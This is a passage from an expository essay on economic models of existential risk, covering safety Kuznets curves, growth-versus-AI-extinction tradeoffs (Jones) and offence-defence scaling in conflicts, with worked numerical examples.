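These numbers are not forecasts. The values of α, β and δ̄ were chosen partly to make the hazard rate peak around year 100 and the curve easy to see. With β at 1.2 instead of 2, the hazard rate would eventually fall by only 0.12% a year. A decline that slow from a peak of 0.18% would leave about a 22% chance of survival. Nobody knows the real value of β. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar point about AI companies: nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

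Depending on the value of γ, growth can shorten humanity's expected survival instead of lengthening it. If γ were 0.8 and nothing else changed, the hazard rate would settle at about 0.2% a year, and humanity could expect to last about another 500 years. A society that stopped at today's technology, with today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, could expect to last 1,000 years, though it too would eventually die out.

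### Aschenbrenner's earlier model

Aschenbrenner first made the argument alone, in a draft dated September 2019 that later writers usually cite in its 2020 version. In that model, workers and scientists are divided between a consumption sector and a safety sector, each with its own technology. The hazard rate rises with total consumption, C, and falls with total output of safety, H:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

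The gap between ε and β determines what happens when both sectors grow in proportion. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard rate falls even if society never devotes a larger share of its resources to safety. If ε is somewhat larger, a fixed share leads to disaster, but moving people into safety work fast enough can save humanity, again only if γ is above 1. If ε is much larger, catastrophe is certain whatever society does, because consumption and population create danger faster than research can create protection.

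Aschenbrenner thought that ε was probably larger than β, because existential risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has, if anything, gone up. He also found the doomed case "surprisingly possible". If research has sharply diminishing returns, as some recent studies suggest, values as ordinary as 0.75 for ε and just under 0.5 for β would produce it. He set this case aside, partly because nothing anyone did would then affect long-run survival.

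In his main simulation, the hazard rate is again 0.1% a year today, but it rises for centuries before it falls, and the chance of survival is 19.3%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get 65% from the same starting rate, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed path of the hazard rate. Raising population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years, which speeds up the economy, increases the chance of survival to 20.8%. People living through the speed-up, and their descendants hundreds of years later, would see only a faster rise in danger. A boom followed by a slump that returns the population to its old path reduces the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

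The long delay makes the theory very hard to test, because the hazard rate should be rising now whether Aschenbrenner is right or wrong. He accepted that this was a reason for caution.

His model also relies on a growing population to keep research going, but demographers generally expect the world's population to stop growing this century. The joint paper avoids this problem by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate.

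### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it works. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), his main objection to Aschenbrenner's solo paper was that it made consumption the source of danger. Consumption does drive climate change, but people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about threats such as engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology. Replacing consumption with technology in the equations would not fix this, because technology also produces the safety goods, and results proved for consumption need not hold for technology.

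He also questioned whether societies can always buy safety. Some dangers need new inventions rather than more workers, and those inventions may be dangerous too. Stockpiling food helps a little against an asteroid, but full protection would require the ability to push asteroids off course. Somebody could use the same ability to push one towards the earth, and Ord, among others, thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

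Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the source of danger, since their hazard rate depends directly on technology. The asteroid problem is harder to dismiss, because in their model it becomes the question of whether β is larger than α, and they offer no evidence that it is. They assume it because otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable and the speed of growth makes no difference. A technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes", which no affordable protection could counter, would violate this assumption. A commenter in the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper made a similar point about Aschenbrenner's original result, arguing that it comes from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

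Some people expect the danger to pass for reasons other than wealth. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. He takes greater unity between nations as an example. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect as any of them, and might take existential risk up to twenty times as seriously. But the risk would have to fall two-hundredfold to go from 20% a century to 0.1%.

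Others expect safety to come from settling space. Thorstad agrees that a second planet would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are only a tiny part of the danger. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Colonies around distant stars might be far enough away to have years of warning, but they are many millennia off, which is too late to end a time of perils that has to be short.

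These objections don't settle whether the hazard rate will fall, but they show that the time of perils hypothesis needs a specific cause for the fall. Of the three causes Thorstad considers, only growing wealth has a worked-out mechanism.

### Evidence that richer societies choose safety

The best evidence that richer societies buy more safety comes from health care. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studied an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Under standard assumptions about people's preferences, the value of life can rise faster than consumption. The best rate of consumption growth may then be well below the fastest possible, or even zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibration, an extra year of life is worth about four years of consumption to people today, and would be worth about ten if they became four times as rich.

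People do seem to behave this way. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, conclude that the standard preferences economists use imply that when incomes rise by 1%, health spending rises by well over 1%. US health spending rose from about 5% of national output in 1960 to more than 17%, according to Jones's summary of his own research (NBER *Research Summary*, 2013). Features of the American health system explain part of the increase, but the share also rose in every OECD country with data.

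This supports the claim that richer people will pay more to stay alive, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction risk. A patient who pays for an operation gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe gets only a fraction of it and would rather leave the expense to others. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter endorses Carl Shulman's objection that Aschenbrenner treats policy as if all humanity made one collective decision. Climate change is a closer comparison because the benefits of restraint are also shared worldwide. Thorstad observes that growing concern for the environment may be enough to prevent the most extreme warming, but is widely agreed to be too slow to prevent irresponsible levels of damage.

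There is little direct evidence on whether richer societies buy more existential safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this far below the relevant total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and most of the work that also prevents smaller disasters. They point out that the figure was presumably zero 300 years ago, because hardly anyone had conceived of a human-made existential catastrophe. The increase fits their theory, but it would also have happened if people had noticed new dangers and responded to them regardless of wealth.

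Even a clear trend in spending would not show how much safety the money buys. Health spending can rise while each additional dollar improves health by less, and the same could be true of spending on protection against pathogens or nuclear war.

Clancy thinks the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner are consistent with the data, but he draws a different lesson from them: safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, because the two compete for the same inventors. He also acknowledges the argument that acceleration would help because a society that gets rich sooner will turn to safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibration allows a rough comparison of acceleration and safety work. Their ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, and a programme that made the hazard rate 3% lower at every future date would raise it by slightly more.

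## Models in which inventing is itself the danger, and the effect of bad policy

In the model above, a ten-year leap in technology helps because it skips ten years of living with dangerous tools. A leap cannot skip the danger of an experiment that has to happen along the way. To cover this kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress too:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × V^ζ × x^β

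V is the amount of technology people add each year, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to V. As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption society keeps.

### Faster progress and total risk

Suppose first that society never gives anything up for safety. If ζ is 1, running a given set of experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the time they take, so the total risk is unchanged. In general, multiplying the speed by m multiplies the total risk from the set by m^(ζ−1).

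| ζ | Yearly hazard when speed doubles | Total risk of the same discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |

Nobody has measured ζ, but a value above 1 would mean that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each before starting the next.

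The result changes if a planner is already making sacrifices for safety. In the earlier calibration, β is 2 and γ (how quickly extra consumption loses its value) is 1.5. With ζ also at 2, doubling the speed would quadruple the hazard rate if the planner did not respond. But safety is now worth more, so the planner cuts consumption by a further 43%, and the hazard rate rises by only 32%. The dangerous period is also half as long, so total risk falls by about a third. Acceleration raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1), which is 5 with these numbers.

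This higher threshold applies only once sacrifices have begun. Before that, the threshold is 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calibration, the planner makes no sacrifices for another 25 years, so their model implies that a brief acceleration today would increase transition risk if ζ is above 1.

The result also relies on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works this way because it reduces the risk from every laboratory by the same proportion, however many there are, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates this advantage of running experiments at the same time, and they expect that acceleration would not tend to reduce risk in other plausible models.

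### Stopping, slowing down and the safest growth rate

If all the danger comes from new discoveries, stopping completely is safest whatever the value of ζ, but slowing down may not help. If ζ is 0.5, halving the speed increases total risk by 41%. Even when ζ is above 1, slowing down makes each step less dangerous but doesn't remove any.

If existing technology is dangerous too and ζ is above 1, state risk favors faster growth while transition risk favors slower growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, in a passage 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version of their paper, that there may then be a limit to how fast growth should be, but that the safest rate is above zero if there is any state risk.

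Suppose existing technology carries a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, new discoveries add another 0.1% a year when technology grows at 2%, and ζ is 2. The table shows the cumulative risk humanity faces each time technology doubles, ignoring any change in safety policy.

| Growth rate | Years to double | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.147 |
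| 1% | 69 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| 2% | 35 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 4% | 17 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| 8% | 9 | 0.009 | 0.139 | 0.147 |

The safest growth rate here is 2%. It would be 1% if discoveries were four times as dangerous, and 4% if they were a quarter as dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that below the safest rate, faster growth improves both consumption and survival. Their abstract gives no figure for that rate, and estimating one would require knowing ζ and how today's risk divides between old technology and new discoveries.

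### Jones's Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones asks when people should stop. In the simplest model in *Life and Growth*, Jones gives each generation a choice between leaving consumption as it is and doing research. Research usually raises consumption by a fixed percentage, g, but has a small chance, π, of killing everyone in that generation. It is worth doing as long as

g > π ÷ (1 − π) × (value of a period of life ÷ consumption)

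If a year of life is worth four years of consumption, research that raises consumption by 2% is worth a risk of death of up to about 0.5%. Once people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption, the limit drops to about 0.2%. When γ is 1 or more, the value of life keeps rising relative to consumption, so eventually even a tiny risk is too much and research stops. When γ is below 1, people may keep accepting the risk and doing research forever.

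In an earlier draft, from 2011, people choose how fast the economy grows, and faster growth causes more deaths. In one example with γ at 0.5, Jones finds that it is best for consumption to grow fivefold every generation. At that rate, the formula gives a 33% chance of death per generation. If that is a single risk shared by everybody, humanity has less than a 2% chance of lasting ten generations. With γ at 1 or more, growth slows to zero, and humanity survives if it has not already died out by then.

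In Jones's fuller model, where research can also save lives, concern for safety might slow consumption growth from 4% to 1% a year, but it never stops growth. The case for a complete halt therefore depends on discoveries that bring danger without protection.

### Growth against extinction risk from AI

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies the same choice to AI, modeling when society should continue rapid progress and when it should stop. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. By the roulette rule, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (10% ÷ 1%) and then stop.

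| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 times today's | 92% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 96% |

In the model, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only one in twelve if γ is 1.5. If the risk were 2% a year, they should not use AI at all, whatever γ is, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

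The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, summarises Jones as finding that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make life when γ is above 1. In the example, infinite wealth would be worth a one-off extinction risk of at most 25% if γ is 1.5, or 14% if it is 2. Jones's exception is AI that helps people live longer. Somebody who cares only about their own lifespan might accept up to a 50% risk of death in return for doubling the years they have left, whatever the value of γ. This calculation doesn't count the people who would have been born later.

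These examples treat growth and danger as independent, but they may be linked. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the world in which AI greatly speeds up innovation may also be the one in which its existential risks are real. If so, people can't combine the high growth rate from an optimistic forecast with the low risk from a sceptical one.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers paying for protection rather than stopping AI development. Jones argues that society underinvests in AI safety even if people care only about themselves. As a rough calculation, if a year of life is worth five years of consumption and the average person has forty years left, then a life is worth 200 years of consumption. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth two years of consumption, and removing a 0.1% risk is worth a fifth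 of a year's. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove, which is very uncertain.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that could replace all human labour. It finds that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might not develop the technology at all if some risk remained. The gains from a very rich future can outweigh this risk only if there is no limit to how good consumption can make life.

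In one of their scenarios, the risk of extinction from AI grows with the economy, rather than AI killing everyone on arrival. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount each year. If it starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, humanity has a 61% chance of lasting a century and a 14% chance of lasting two. If growth were twice as fast, the chance of lasting a century would be 37%. A variant puts a ceiling on the hazard rate, but this only delays extinction because the rate never falls.

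### When safety cannot speed up

The earlier example, in which technology speeds up while protection keeps to a fixed timetable, is a special case of a general formula. In this formula, safety measures divide the hazard rate by (1 + t)² and technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k, where k describes how fast technology advances. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). If t is measured in thousands of years, the rate starts at 0.1% a year.

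For k below 1, the cumulative risk over all time is 1 ÷ (1 − k).

| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0% |

At k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but humanity faces as much risk within 3,000 years as it would ever face at k = 0.5. Safety therefore has to improve much faster than technology adds danger.

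Halting technological progress is the best option here, unlike in the simpler model of state risk, because safety keeps improving even if technology does not. If safety sped up too, faster progress would help again. Doubling the speed of both at k = 0.5 would halve cumulative risk to 1 and raise the chance of survival from 14% to 37%. The example is therefore most relevant to protection that develops at its own pace, such as trust between rival governments. Vaccines and better sensors are more likely to speed up along with technology.

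### Governments that buy too little safety

The optimistic result assumes that governments spend as much on safety as it is worth. In a 2024 essay on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards that give no special weight to distant generations. They put the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade at 1.85%, and estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending during that decade would cut it by at least 0.1 percentage points.

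If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving about 8 million lives at $50,000 each. Even if the United States paid the whole cost and counted only its own 340 million people, it would spend about $1.2 million per life saved. American agencies commonly approve safety rules that cost up to about $10 million per life saved. The estimates of the risk and of the spending's effect are both educated guesses, but the cost per life would stay within that limit even if the spending were only an eighth as effective.

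Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that $400 billion is about 0.06% of the world's consumption over the decade. β would have to be at least 87 for so small a sacrifice to cut the risk by 5%, but they set it at 2 in their calibration. With returns that high, the first sacrifices would already be worth about twenty times their cost, and the planner would not wait another 25 years to start making them. Returns cannot stay so high for long, because nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk. The estimate is evidence that governments have neglected cheap protection, but it is little guide to what further protection will cost once they have bought the cheap kind.

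Short horizons are one possible reason for the neglect. In the calibration, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. A government that discounted it at 20% would value benefits five years away at little more than a third of what it would value them at today. It would start spending on safety about 70 years later than the planner. The hazard rate would peak at roughly 0.75% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about one in eight.

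Countries also leave safety to each other. If the danger comes equally from twenty countries of the same size, each can remove only a twentieth of it by its own restraint. In the long run, this makes the hazard rate about eleven times as high as it would be if they decided together. But the rate still falls as they get richer, so faster growth helps. Undervaluing safety by a constant factor delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

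Military rivalry could prevent the decline altogether. A comment apparently by Shulman in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive countries to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Wealth makes it easier to give up some consumption, but not to give up a weapon that a rival may keep.

In the calibrated model, if rivalry stops every country from sacrificing anything for safety, the hazard rate rises by 2% a year from today's 0.1%. Humanity then has an even chance of lasting another 135 years. Halving the growth rate would extend that to about 207 years, and stopping technological growth would extend it to 693. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure can reverse their conclusion about speed. In this case, slowing down gives governments more time to reach an agreement, but humanity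 cannot survive indefinitely unless they do.

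## Models of attackers and defenders who improve together

The economic models treat danger as a by-product of growth and leave out attackers, such as terrorist groups or invading armies, who search for the places where protection is weakest. An attacker's chance of success depends on what both attacker and defender have invested, so growth that strengthens both could favour either.

Economists model such conflicts with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success based on the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. Investment can be money, soldiers or hours of work, and success can be the chance of winning or an amount, such as territory captured. In a common version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, the attacker's chance of winning is A ÷ (A + D). An attacker who spends $3 million against a defender's $1 million wins 75% of the time,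 and still does if both sides double their spending.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a common definition of the offence–defence balance takes this for granted. If the balance is 3 to 1, then $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, and $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. They doubt that this holds in general. A wall along half a border does little good, because an army can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. To track such changes, they use two measures:

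- Ratio-for-success compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect a chosen level of success. The higher the ratio, the easier the attack.
- Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker can expect to do when the two investments stand in a fixed proportion, such as one to one.

If either measure first rises and then falls as both sides invest more, the conflict shows offensive-then-defensive scaling, which means growth helps attackers at first and defenders later.

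### Ten software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's clearest example is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. Suppose a program has ten flaws and nobody adds new ones. Attackers and defenders search separately, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. If each side puts in effort e, the attacker finds e flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any particular one is (10 − e) ÷ 10. So

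expected zero-days = e × (10 − e) ÷ 10

| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Effort needed to expect one zero-day, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When the two sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that more and more of the attacker's discoveries are ones the defender already knows about.

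Growth may start to favour defenders only at high levels of effort. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to keep 9.9 of its ten, and growth favours attackers until each side finds 500. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result at low effort but not at high effort. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender at every level of effort.

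The assumption that nobody adds new flaws matters more, because defenders never catch up if programmers create flaws faster than defenders can find them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue, with new ones arriving while defenders deal with old ones. The long-run number of open flaws stays the same when AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, but rises when it speeds up only attack. Equal progress therefore favours defenders in the end only if they can remove flaws faster than new ones appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more.

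Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. An army can attack at any of ten points, and it needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With four units a side, only 0.8 get through. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker loses the whole unit it sends to each and nothing gets through. In a 1991 model with several dozen parameters, attackers also gain from larger forces at first and lose from them later.

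### When growth should eventually favour defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, although it can also occur without them:

- **Local defence superiority:** an attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender has fully covered.
- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
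- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point, and can do real damage there.
- **Aggregative success:** the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through if ten come in, and ten get through if a hundred come in. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the air with so many interceptors that no path to the ship remained open, but the interceptors would then get in each other's way or destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in the number of missiles on both sides to favour attackers throughout.

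The defender can do better by raising the ratio of interceptors to missiles. If interceptors fail independently, an attack by 1,000 missiles would average one hit against three interceptors per missile, and an attack by a million would average one hit against six per missile. The defender's spending must therefore keep growing faster than the attacker's, though only somewhat faster.

Defence against drone swarms may meet the saturation condition. Defensive drones could hover in a fixed space, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders one after another, so a large enough swarm might close off the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and the possibility matters only if drones become the main defence against other drones.

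They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether such attacks meet the conditions depends on what counts as a point of attack. If each possible pathogen is a separate point and vaccines are the defence, defenders cannot reach saturation, because an attacker could design a pathogen that no existing vaccine covers. If the points are the routes by which pathogens reach people, such as air, water and touch, there are only a few. Filtering the air in a building works even against airborne pathogens that nobody has seen before. Saturation would mean equipping most of the places where people gather, which would be expensive but finite.

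Local defence superiority is also less certain for pathogens than for software. A patch can remove a flaw completely, whereas a filter or mask only makes infection less likely. Partial protection might be enough, since an outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Above that threshold, contagion makes a gap in defences far more damaging than in the invasion model, because an attacker who succeeds in one city may not need to attack any others.

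Even where all four conditions hold, they apply only as both sides invest more in an existing kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that technology can also change the terms of a conflict or create a new kind, as computers did. When a new kind of attack appears, neither side has invested much in it, and at that stage more investment by both sides helps attackers. If inventors create new kinds of attack faster than defenders reach saturation against the old ones, a society could spend most of its time in these dangerous early stages.

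### Large organisations with a head start

Anyone can search for a software flaw, but new technology is often available at first only to organisations that can afford it. Clancy bases a model on the delay before others get it. Developing new technology can take many people. At its peak, the atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand American workers, and the companies that developed mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 each employ thousands. Clancy argues that groups bent on mass killing tend to be small because most people won't join them, while people who work on protection can recruit, raise money and ask for advice openly.

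In the model, the number of technological capabilities grows at a rate g each year. A share s of new capabilities are useful for defence, and a share o for attack. Large organisations can use them immediately, and small groups have to wait T years. If all the defenders are large organisations and all the attackers are small groups, then

defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

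Suppose discoveries are equally likely to be defensive or offensive and the delay, T, is 20 years. The ratio of defenders' capabilities to attackers' is about 1.5 when capabilities grow at 2% a year and 2.2 when they grow at 4%. Faster science raises this ratio because more inventions arrive during the delay. This is true even if most inventions are dangerous, although attackers may then still have more capabilities in total. Clancy gives no value for T, and his figure of 20 years is for an earlier delay, between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it.

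Clancy also considers what happens if AI gives small groups immediate access to a fraction, x, of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. They then have everything that is at least T years old, plus x of the rest. Dividing the defenders' total by this gives

ratio = (s ÷ o) ÷ [(1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T + x]

The formula in Clancy's appendix ends in "+ 1" instead of "+ x", apparently by mistake. With "+ 1", setting x to zero would not give back the original model, and defenders could never be ahead if s and o were equal. The corrected formula supports Clancy's conclusion that faster growth still helps if x is below 1, but it also caps the defenders' lead.

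| Fraction that leaks immediately | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 4% growth | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.2 | No limit |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The benefit of faster growth depends on the delay staying the same. If growth doubles from 2% to 4% but technology also reaches small groups in ten years instead of 20, the ratio stays at about 1.5. The model also leaves out states as attackers, although a nuclear first strike would come from a state. It only counts capabilities, and attackers keep gaining them even as defenders pull further ahead. A single capability that defenders can't counter might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

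### How each side responds to the other

Clancy's defenders have better tools but don't choose which to develop. Tabarrok, who made the case for antidotes to black balls, argues that people who predict disaster from a new weapon usually make the mistake of extrapolating the attack while assuming that nobody else will respond. Accurate long-range rifles made it far easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than losing its carriers. A prediction that ignores the response therefore gives an upper limit on the damage, and owners of more valuable targets can afford more ways to protect them.

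Clancy cites evidence that medical research responds to danger. Research funding at the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease. Funding for its infectious disease institute grew sharply in the 1980s in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. After May 2020, about one new scientific paper in twenty concerned Covid-19. The bioterrorism funding is the best support for Tabarrok's argument, because it came before any attack had caused mass deaths.

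The argument works only if effective protection exists, it costs less than the loss, and defenders buy it in time. The rifle example is less reassuring on timing, since a gunman with a rifle killed President Kennedy in an open car in 1963. An upper limit on the damage is also not very reassuring when that limit is human extinction.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which an attacker's investment both strengthens attacks and makes existing defences less effective. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success if neither side invests, and the defender's investment cuts this to 9%. If the attacker then doubles the strength of its attacks, the chance rises to 17%. If it also learns to evade the defences, halving their effect, the chance rises to 27%. An attacker gains more from learning to evade defences when the defender has invested more in them.

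Under Bono's assumptions about diminishing returns, the contest settles at a single level of investment on each side rather than escalating endlessly. Where it settles depends on how easily attackers can erode defences and how well defenders share information. If each kind of attack has to be detected separately, a defender with more systems to protect spreads its effort more thinly, and protection eventually becomes worthless as the number of systems grows, but if a warning about one attack helps detect all the others, the number of systems makes no difference. Bono suggests that organisations will share too little information, because the benefit goes mostly to others, and will spend too much on private defences that merely send attackers elsewhere.

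### Easier attack and the cost of war

In these models, the harm to avoid is a successful attack. Preparing for war also makes states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe find that states are best off when defence is very strong, worst off when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, and somewhat better off again when offence is very strong.

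In one model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defence is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As attacking gets easier, each state needs a larger army to keep the peace, and both become poorer. Past a certain point, deterrence fails and they fight. Wars are worst when neither attack nor defence has the advantage, because extra arms then make the most difference to who wins, and both states spend heavily on them. If offence becomes stronger still, striking matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms, and wars are shorter and more decisive.

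A simplified example shows how war can look better than peace. Suppose each state must spend 40% of its income on arms every year to prevent an attack, leaving 60% to live on. If it fights a rival of the same size and wins, it has twice the income and no longer needs an army. With an even chance of winning, it can expect an average of 100% of its present income, before the cost of the war. War therefore gives a better average result than peace if it costs little enough. Bressler and colleagues point to the unification of Japan and China after long periods of warfare between rival states, but they also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of slaughter. Uniting by agreement would bring the same savings without a war.

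The result is a reason not to assume that easier attack always makes the world worse. It gives much less reason for hope about existential risk, because the right-hand side of the U depends on somebody surviving to benefit from the peace. If both states had weapons that could kill everyone, no winner would be left to take the other's income, and the average in the example would fall towards zero.

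### Attacks that need to succeed only once

An attacker's average success can be a poor guide to danger. In the software example, raising each side's effort from five to nine cuts the expected number of zero-days from 2.5 to 0.9. But if each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort, the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day falls only from over 99% to 90%. It drops to zero only when the defender finds the tenth flaw. If one zero-day were enough to cause a catastrophe, nearly all the benefit of defence would come from the last unit of effort.

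*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's expected gain is zero even if it has the advantage on each one, and it sometimes gives up without a fight. For example, a defender with a 99% chance of holding each of 100 fronts has only a 37% chance of holding them all.

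Defences arranged in layers, so that an attacker has to get through all of them, reverse this arithmetic. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers n layers that each fail with probability p, facing N independent attacks. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If each layer fails one time in ten, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks gets through six layers is about 0.1%. Nine layers give the same chance for a million attacks, and twelve for a billion. One more layer is enough to offset a tenfold increase in attacks.

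Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop, because they can break layers of defense one at a time. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting the attacker at each attempt. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is under 5%, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to about one in 50 million. This assumes that defenders remove every attacker they detect and repair all the damage. Defenders can lock out a computer intruder they detect, but detecting a contagious pathogen after its release doesn't undo the release.

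Layers of defence are also much less useful if they share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that attackers know a way round all of them at once, adding more layers cannot reduce the risk below 1%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that attackers' advantage in causing rare failures of a whole financial system compounds as both sides improve, and that only structural changes made beforehand reduce the irreversible part of the danger.

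Defenders against existential attacks also have to keep improving forever. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, each layer of defense independently fails one time in ten, and the number of attempted attacks grows tenfold every century. Adding one layer per century only keeps the hazard rate at 0.1%, so humanity has no chance of surviving forever. Adding two per century, at a steady pace, cuts the rate tenfold each century and gives humanity about a 96% chance of surviving forever.

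## Long-run statistics on war and disaster deaths

Only the historical record can show whether technology has so far helped attackers or defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) relies mainly on a graph of the worldwide rate of death in war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok asks what theory of the offence–defence balance could explain why war killed people at about the same rate in 1640, with swords and horses, as in 1940, with tanks and aircraft. He concludes that anyone who expects a new technology to upset the balance needs strong evidence, and he makes similar arguments about computer security and biological attacks.

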